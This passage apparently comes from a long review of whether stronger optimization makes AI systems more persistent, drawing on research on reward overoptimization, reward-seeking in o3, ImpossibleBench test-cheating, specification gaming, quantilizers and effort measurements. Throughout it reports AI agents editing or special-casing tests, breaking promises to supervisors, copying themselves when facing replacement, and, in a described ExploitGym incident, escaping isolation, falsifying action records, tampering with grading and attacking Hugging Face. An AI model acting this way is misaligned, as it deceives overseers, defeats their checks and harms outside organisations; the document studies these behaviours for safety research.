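The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

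They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data both gave better true scores. They fitted a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, for reinforcement learning. It moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same gain, so they warn against using KL to compare different methods.

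Fresh human judgements can delay the fall. If developers retrain the reward model in $k$ rounds during optimization, the formula predicts that the final true reward will be higher by $\beta d \ln k$, or about $1.39\,\beta d$ for four rounds. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round.

A larger model may not be a stronger optimizer. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL. Pan and colleagues found that larger models did exploit the proxy more in most of their tasks. Both findings could hold if a larger network matters mainly because it lets training reach policies that a smaller one cannot represent. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the number of answers determines the optimization pressure, regardless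 of the model's size. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so their comparison is limited evidence.

Best-of-$n$ is also a simple form of run-time search, because the system compares alternatives while answering. If a filter rejected the winning answer, the system could deliver the runner-up, and it would have up to $n-1$ such fallbacks. Gao and colleagues did not test this. In their results, more search brings a higher score on the assigned objective, even after the designer would have wanted the search to stop.

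*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the standard of truth. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

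### Obstacles in hide-and-seek

In the experiments so far, the optimizer faced no obstacles. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI described a setting in which two teams of agents kept creating obstacles for each other. They trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the reverse. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

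The reward rule stayed the same throughout training, yet the teams went through six strategies:

| Games played, roughly | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Move boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building |
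| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last strategy, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Riding a box worked because of an oversight in the simulation, which let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was holding would move with it.

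Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update to the network. The agents reached the ramp defence with batches of 64,000 or 32,000 short stretches of play, but training never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. Scale alone was not enough, because fewer strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less.

This sequence comes much closer to tenacity than the boat does. The seekers' objective stayed the same, the hiders blocked it twice, and the seekers found a new route each time. But finding each route took tens or hundreds of millions of games. Within a single game, the seekers used only what their networks had already learned, so a seeker from the shelter-building period that met a locked wall would not have worked out how to use a ramp before the game ended. As in Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, the training process got around the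 obstacles, rather than a single agent in a single attempt.

A follow-up test suggests that the agents' skills were fairly rigid. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks in the same world and let them continue learning. The trained agents did only a little better than untrained ones on most tasks. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had played hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents. A general understanding of shelters should have given them a large advantage.

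### Training that teaches models to please a grader

Unlike the agents in these older experiments, which had no representation of being scored, language models can represent their own training and so can aim at the score itself. If a model carries that aim from one task to another, training could produce persistence that extends beyond any single habit.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether reinforcement learning produces this aim. A model that aims to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its output) will usually behave in the same way as one that aims to do what its developers intend, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

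They did this by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the model follows its grader, each copy should use its own grader's preferred style more than the other copy does. The documents described only what people or graders wanted, not how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

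For a feature such as double quotation marks, the score is the difference between two log-odds:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{grader}}}{1-p_{\text{grader}}} - \ln \frac{p_{\text{other}}}{1-p_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{grader}}$ is how often the feature appears when it would satisfy only the grader, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is how often it appears when it would satisfy only the opposing authority. A positive score means the model follows the grader's preference more often. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, and the method identified the right one in most cases. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users.

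They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others.

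One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

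The promise acts as an obstacle. The late version got past it most of the time or hardly ever, depending on what it believed about the grader. Its ability was the same in both cases, so its belief about the goal decided whether it used that ability. A fixed habit like the boat's cannot explain this kind of tenacity, because the model's behaviour changes with the supposed source of reward. Such a model might therefore persist at a task only while it believes the task earns reward.

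Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning longer, and found that none accounted for the trend. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

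The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, believes that today's models have nonetheless largely converged on reward-seeking. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had rewarded in training, as an example of the tendency carrying over to new situations.

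### Why training might spread persistence

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the separate training pressures on a trait, and tests it across several models and training methods. The aim is to give researchers numbers for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to help developers address the root causes of misaligned traits. Researchers could presumably measure the pressures on persistence in the same way.

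*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, where success makes each kind of attempt proportionally more common, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if not, $w$ is the attempt's reward, and bars mark averages. Suppose the trait is trying another route after a failure. A model does this in 20% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% of the others. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.032, so the trait's share rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27%. Persistence becomes more common because it is correlated with success, even though it isn't rewarded directly.

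The equation also shows that this would not happen if the covariance were zero. That would be the case if retrying never helped in training, or if the model never retried, because training cannot reinforce something that does not occur. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that traits linked to reward became more common even though they earned no reward themselves, and that traits linked to failure became less common.

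*Physics of RL*, an online essay, describes a toy model in which more varied training could make reward-seeking more common. A habit such as circling a lagoon earns reward in one environment, while reasoning about what the scorer will reward can earn it in all of them. In the model, such reasoning eventually dominates if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. The same argument could apply to a general tendency to look for another route, but the essay is about reward-seeking and includes no test of persistence.

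### The origin of the goal stayed the same

All these studies vary optimization, but none varies goal origin, so they support only half of the claim about tenacity. They show that a system can pursue an assigned goal hard and inventively, and that more optimization often takes it further toward that goal. They cannot show that origin makes no difference, because none includes a system with a self-grounded goal. Their results would be the same even if such a system persisted twice as long as an equally capable one with an assigned goal.

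A defender of the origin view could even cite the o3 result in support. Invented documents raised the late version's promise-breaking from 9% to 87%, which suggests that it was not firmly attached to honesty or to finishing the task. By contrast, information alone is unlikely to make an animal lose interest in food. A defender of the optimization view can reply that the model may have been firmly attached to reward and only changed its beliefs about how to get it. The experiment does not settle this, because it altered those beliefs but never tried to replace reward as the goal.

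Some experiments vary how a reward comes about. Baker and colleagues compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, which researchers call "intrinsic motivation". The agents rewarded for novelty moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only new box positions, and much less when it counted novelty in everything they observed. But the name is misleading here, because programmers write the reward for novelty just as they write the reward for hiding.

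*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes a little closer. In earlier work, its authors rewarded agents for satisfying simulated needs and gave them an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned more reward. Unlike the boat, for which circling was the best policy available, these agents settled for a shortcut that a stronger optimizer would have given up. The new experiments replaced the hand-written reward with one selected by an automatic search, but the new reward did not protect against a shortcut that was absent during the search. The change in the reward's source was limited, because the search still selected whatever best served the designer's goal.

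## Language model agents that keep going when blocked

In hide-and-seek, the seekers needed millions of games of training to get past each new obstacle. A language model agent can sometimes find another route within a single attempt, without further training. These agents therefore offer more direct evidence on whether run-time search makes an individual system tenacious.

### How a language model becomes an agent

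On its own, a language model only continues a text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program, called a scaffold, that can operate tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

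Suppose an agent repairing a faulty program edits a file, runs the tests and gets a message that one failed. That message is now part of the text, so the agent can take the failure into account in its next edit. The maze robot worked in much the same way. Whenever it bumped into a piece of wall, it added that piece to its incomplete map and planned again.

The loop is a form of run-time search, because the system tries an action, checks the result and uses it to choose what to try next. Reasoning models can also search before they act, by comparing several plans in a written chain of thought and dropping the bad ones. Developers use reinforcement learning to make this reasoning reach correct answers more often. But the search is less orderly than the maze planner's. A language model agent has no numbered list of every open cell, so it can overlook a short detour or repeat a step that makes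 no progress, as the company data assistant did with its 254 identical queries.

### Detours by early reasoning models

In 2024, OpenAI tested o1, one of the first reasoning models, on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. In one exercise, a fault in the test kept the target from starting. The model got the flag anyway, through a part of the testing system that it was not supposed to use.

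*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* emphasizes that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve general puzzles rather than to hack, and concludes that driven behaviour "comes automatically" with that skill. The case fits the definition of tenacity, since o1 reached the same outcome by a new route in a single run. But one incident cannot show that the behaviour is automatic. Training that rewards solving puzzles can also reinforce a habit of looking for other routes, so o1 may have learned persistence along with the skill.

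Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to beat a strong chess program. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often cheated without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The optimization view predicts this difference, although a single game is limited evidence for it.

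In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described similar behaviour on more realistic research tasks. Models such as o3 found increasingly sophisticated ways to fool the automatic scoring. In tasks like these, however, it can be hard to tell cheating from an unusual but legitimate solution.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by using tasks that no model could pass honestly. They changed the automatic tests in two established sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A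 program that passed every test must have broken the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheated.

The benchmark contains 349 repair tasks from real software and 103 shorter programming puzzles, each in two versions. One version has a single wrong expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

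GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the puzzles with a wrong answer. More capable models generally cheated more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models also differed in how many methods they used to cheat, such as editing the tests or writing code that treated them as special cases. This variety matters more for tenacity than how often they cheated. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats, while the Claude models edited the tests in at least 79% of theirs.

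Zhong and colleagues then blocked that route by making the tests read-only. This worked particularly well against Opus 4.1 but did not stop other methods of cheating. This setup comes close to the experiment the optimization view calls for, in which researchers close the obvious route and see which systems have another. When the researchers hid the tests completely, cheating fell almost to zero. An agent cannot easily work around a test it cannot see, just as the maze planner cannot open a door missing from its map.

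Feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the ordinary repair tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the software, which takes longer to gain on a hard task.

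As with Krcah's evolved creatures, whether this counts as tenacity depends on which outcome is considered. An agent that rewrites a test is still trying to pass it but has given up on following the instructions.

### More training and longer reasoning

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides how well they search. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes closer comparisons in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a sales agent cannot reach its quota with valid sales, but its emails contain invalid ones that it could count. In another, an agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made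 up a summary of the missing article.

The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made one model by training the other further, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The further-trained model exploited loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used programming problems. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the original models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

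They also kept the model the same and let it reason for longer, which is the closest these studies come to varying search depth alone. For several models, they raised the reasoning limit from 2,480 tokens (words or parts of words) to 16,000. All six models exploited loopholes more often with the higher limit, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. In the sales setting, longer reasoning made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more and the two Claude models cheat less. The Claude models also cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with a little.

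These results support the optimization view only modestly. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to find a loophole and to notice that nobody would want it used. Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect than extra reasoning, which suggests that what a model has learned to aim for matters at least as much as how long it searches.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents persisting past a block is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent retrieves a flag by using one specified flaw in a program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be beaten this way. The instructions told agents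 to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail for using any other approach.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, got into the company's servers and reached private data.

According to Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarized the findings under the same title, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task within four hours. They kept going because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days on an obstacle that existed only in their beliefs about the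 test.

The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR used AI systems to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited getting a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents, with some citing more than one reason. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that they joined even though they recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task.

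Some agents took part in experiments that would likely ruin the agents' own results, so that others could learn about the scorer. Organizers looked for volunteers that had little budget left or already expected disqualification. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting, because it decided that the benefit was too small to justify the risk of failing its own task.

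These decisions resemble the maze planner's calculations more than an animal's struggle to stay alive. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a system that intrinsically cared would not put completing someone's goals ahead of its own existence. Some of the ExploitGym agents put the group's success ahead of continuing their own runs. An enactivist could reasonably take this as a sign that the agents had no self-grounded goals, but that would mean hundreds of agents kept up a difficult project for days without such goals.

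The incident is weaker evidence about why the agents were so persistent. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not run the research model itself, and OpenAI removed some details of its training from the published report. Nobody gave a weaker model the same tasks under the same conditions. Agents also received requests from one another that they may have treated as instructions, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in some situations. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and did not have time to carefully check the labels for motives.

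### How much the prompt explains

Amanda Gefter argues in her Quanta essay that people script the AI behaviour that frightens them. Hinton had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it, which he took as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. Gefter looked up the transcripts of the test, by Apollo Research, and found that the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also planted an email explaining how it could copy itself. In another famous story, GPT-4 persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The researchers had told it to hire someone and had supplied the account and a false name.

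Gefter is right about these tests. They show that a model will carry out an extreme instruction, but not how far it would go with an ordinary one. The refund test has a milder form of the same weakness, because the passenger asked her assistant to try anything it could think of. In other tests, the prompts were neutral or told the model to hold back.

| Test | What the prompt said | What happened |
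|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's server test | Achieve the goal at all cost | A model copied itself to another server |
| Refund test | Keep trying anything | Assistants sent between 8 and 187 messages |
| ImpossibleBench puzzles, looser prompt | Follow the specification and leave the tests alone | GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time |
| The same puzzles, strict prompt | Also stop and explain if a test is flawed | GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time, o3 33% |
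| ImpossibleBench repair tasks, strict prompt | Also stop and explain if a test is flawed | GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, o3 49% |
| ExploitGym | Use only the specified flaw | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |

The puzzles and repair tasks in the table are the versions with contradictory tests. The looser prompt contained no instruction to pass the tests, although the models may have inferred from the feedback after each failure that passing mattered. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repair tasks. The ExploitGym agents went much further than their instructions allowed. Scripting therefore cannot account for all the persistence.

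The same figures also support part of Gefter's argument, because a few sentences reduced GPT-5's cheating from most of the puzzles to hardly any. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let them hand an impossible repair task to a human, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents they could skip tasks they could not solve. In the setting with the empty file, this brought cheating below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. They expect specific warnings to work less well in real use, where people cannot foresee every loophole.

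This sensitivity to instructions fits the origin view. However, the agents tried one route after another even though none of them needed a flag or a passing grade to go on existing. This kind of tenacity therefore does not require a self-grounded goal, although these studies, like the reinforcement learning experiments, included no system with such a goal for comparison.

### Whether newer models go further

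If tenacity depended only on capability, each new generation of models should go further than the last. One comparison fits this pattern. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The Claude models in ImpossibleBench were an exception to this pattern, since the newer and more capable ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues saw less improvement among OpenAI's models. More capable models therefore do not necessarily break more rules. Differences in training are a likely reason, although the benchmark did not test that.

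GPT-6 Astra's attacks were simulated, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents took 19 actions against outsiders, including trying to get malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake online personas to help. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off some safeguards and not told them to stay offline. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

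The same doubt applies to four other incidents, which Anthropic reported from cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believes its targets are fictional may be persistent without being willing to hurt anyone.

Good behaviour in a test can also mislead, because a model may avoid misbehaving when it suspects it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to voice such suspicions, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. In their own settings, models very rarely said they might be in a test, though some may have suspected it without saying so.

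A model that cheats or attacks less often may be just as tenacious, since it may still try every permitted route and refuse only the harmful ones. To find out, researchers would have to count the legitimate alternatives it tries before it stops.

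## When strong optimizers stop or hold back

A better optimizer is not always harder to stop, so tenacity does not come from optimization power alone. Designers can build planners that search very well and still give up at an obstacle. Language model agents also stop when nobody intended them to, often with most of their budget unused.

### Planners with limits

A planner with a short horizon considers only what it can reach within a fixed number of moves. If the maze planner stopped numbering cells at 10, it would never find the target, T, because the shortest way round the U-shaped wall takes 12 moves. It would correctly check every route of up to 10 moves and then stay where it was. A short horizon also removes most reasons for self-protection, since a precaution that only begins to help on move 30 is worth nothing to a planner that looks 10 moves ahead.

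A fixed budget works similarly. A chess program with one second per move plays the best move it has found in that time, even if another second would have revealed a better one.

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose T is worth 20 points, each move subtracts one, and the robot takes the first route it finds with a net value of at least 5. It might take a 14-move route and never discover the 12-move one. This makes it less thorough but not much less tenacious. If someone blocks its route, it searches until it finds another that meets the threshold. If the only plan still worth at least 5 points involves breaking down a door, it breaks down the door, because the threshold doesn't restrict how it earns those points.

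*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, mentions the related problem that a satisficer might build a maximizer, a system that always picks the highest-scoring action, because doing so is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to avoid this problem, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left:

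$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a person trying to recover £350 would be equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, which score from 1 to 100. The top plan, forging a document, has a cost of £1,000 that the score leaves out. The other plans have no hidden cost.

| Method of choosing | Average score | Expected hidden cost |
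|---|---|---|
| Copy the person ($q = 1$) | 50.5 | £10 |
| 0.25-quantilizer | 88 | £40 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | £100 |
| Maximizer | 100 | £1,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer gets about nine-tenths of the maximizer's improvement in score at a tenth of the expected cost. Taylor proved that for any hidden cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The bound holds because a quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most 10 times as much harm on average as copying the person, and in the example it reaches that limit. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same cap on each action's probability achieves higher expected utility.

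The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the ten highest-scoring of the person's 100 plans all involved forgery, the 0.1-quantilizer would forge a document every time. The online essay *when to use quantilization* points out that the bound also depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral. If they can also be very good, the hidden benefits of a person's actions may make up for the hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only copying the base distribution offers any guarantee.

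Quantilizers also become riskier when they retry after a failure. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and retrying is also a repeated choice. Suppose every plan except the forgery now fails. The 0.1-quantilizer has a 10% chance of forging a document each time it chooses. If it chooses afresh after every failure, the chance that it does so within ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. For the person choosing among all 100 plans, the chance over ten attempts is about 10%. A quantilizer therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop trying, because its design restrains only individual choices.

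### The coffee objection

Melanie Mitchell uses the example of a coffee errand to object to the idea that intelligent agents naturally go to extremes. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, she responded to Hinton's argument about self-preservation, calling it a very old argument that seems obvious to many people because it describes the "rational" thing to do. She said that people sent for coffee could also reason that more money and power would make the errand safer, but they don't try to acquire them. She concluded that the argument depends on a false assumption about how intelligence works.

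A defender of the optimization view can reply that fetching coffee is a small objective. Suppose success is worth £5 to the person on the errand, and there is one chance in a thousand that someone will stop them. Removing that risk is worth half a penny, so almost any precaution would cost more than it is worth. A far more intelligent planner with the same objective would make the same calculation and go to the café without taking precautions.

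According to this reply, how far an agent goes depends on the scope of its goal, regardless of where the goal came from. A thirsty person who wants the coffee for themselves doesn't seize the café either, although thirst is about as self-grounded as a goal can be. The reply also fits the writer Ted Chiang's suggestion, which Mitchell herself cited, that it is large corporations that really pursue one goal whatever the consequences. Their employees also fetch coffee without incident, but the pursuit of profit, unlike a coffee errand, is never finished. Corporations also have far more power than a person on an errand, so scope is not the only difference.

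The limit has to be in the objective itself, and a modest-sounding instruction does not guarantee that. Suppose a robot maximizes the probability of delivering one cup of coffee and gives no weight to anything else. It can always raise that probability, for example from 99.9% to 99.99%, by guarding against rarer accidents, so pursuing even this small goal can take unlimited effort.

According to this reply, power alone still cannot explain tenacity. Two planners with identical search ability will go to very different lengths if one has an objective with a finishing point and a penalty for side effects, and the other has neither. The claim that stronger optimizers are more tenacious therefore holds only when their objectives are comparable. That doesn't establish the origin view, because a designer could assign either objective.

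In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a kind of coffee test on AI agents. Ten models did seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the instructions usually ruled out. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a higher-priority account that was not assigned to it. In another, it had to preserve a training run that was about to be stopped because of its cost, and could disable the cost controls.

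Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Most agents behaved much as Mitchell would expect, and more of them took drastic steps when the objective required it. Because the tasks were short, the results are weaker evidence about agents with open-ended goals.

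More training on an objective does not steadily increase this kind of reasoning either. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B on 76 prompts about actions such as evading shutdown. In the earliest version, saved before reinforcement learning, 25.0% of answers contained reasoning in favour of such actions. The figure peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. The training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, which may have narrowed the model's behaviour instead of encouraging it to seek power. The test scored what the model wrote rather than what it did, and the two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of answers.

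### Ability and effort

A system may also stop because it puts little of its ability into the goal. Everitt and colleagues measured this with their goal-directedness score, using four tasks with three to five blocks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
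- Plan and execute: build those two towers, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and random passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate what the model could achieve in the first task, the researchers asked it in a separate test to measure a single block as accurately as it could, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added errors of this size to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model would reach if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the test.

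All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, said it should probably measure them again, and went ahead with a poor arrangement. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the typical error of about 1 cm in each reading.

Skill at the separate parts of a task did not predict effort. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model.

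Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging and discouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Prompts can therefore change how much effort a model makes, but even with encouragement, Gemini performed far below its ability in this test.

A model may score low because its training favoured short answers and quick completion, which compete with careful measurement, rather than because it lacks drive. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way animals always weigh a goal against background needs such as saving energy.

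Weak systems can also show a lot of drive. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave agents that operate a desktop computer 90 requests that were unsafe in context, ambiguous or impossible. An AI judge recorded whether each agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it succeeded. Llama-3.2-11B, one of the smallest models, set out to do so in 88.8% of tasks but succeeded in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so less often, in 63.3% of tasks, but succeeded in 38.9%. Counting only completed harm would have made the smaller model look more restrained.

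One request was to set aside 20,000 GB of disk space as extra memory, which was impossible on the machine. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried one terminal command after another, and sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the machine would no longer start. The agents kept finding new things to try, but a system with better judgement would have stopped sooner.

Agents can also spend effort on actions that don't help them reach their goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B that had to cross a small grid to a goal behind a locked door. It fetched the key and opened the door in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Some of what looks like planning to overcome an obstacle may therefore be a learned tendency to pick up keys.

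### Stopping with budget left

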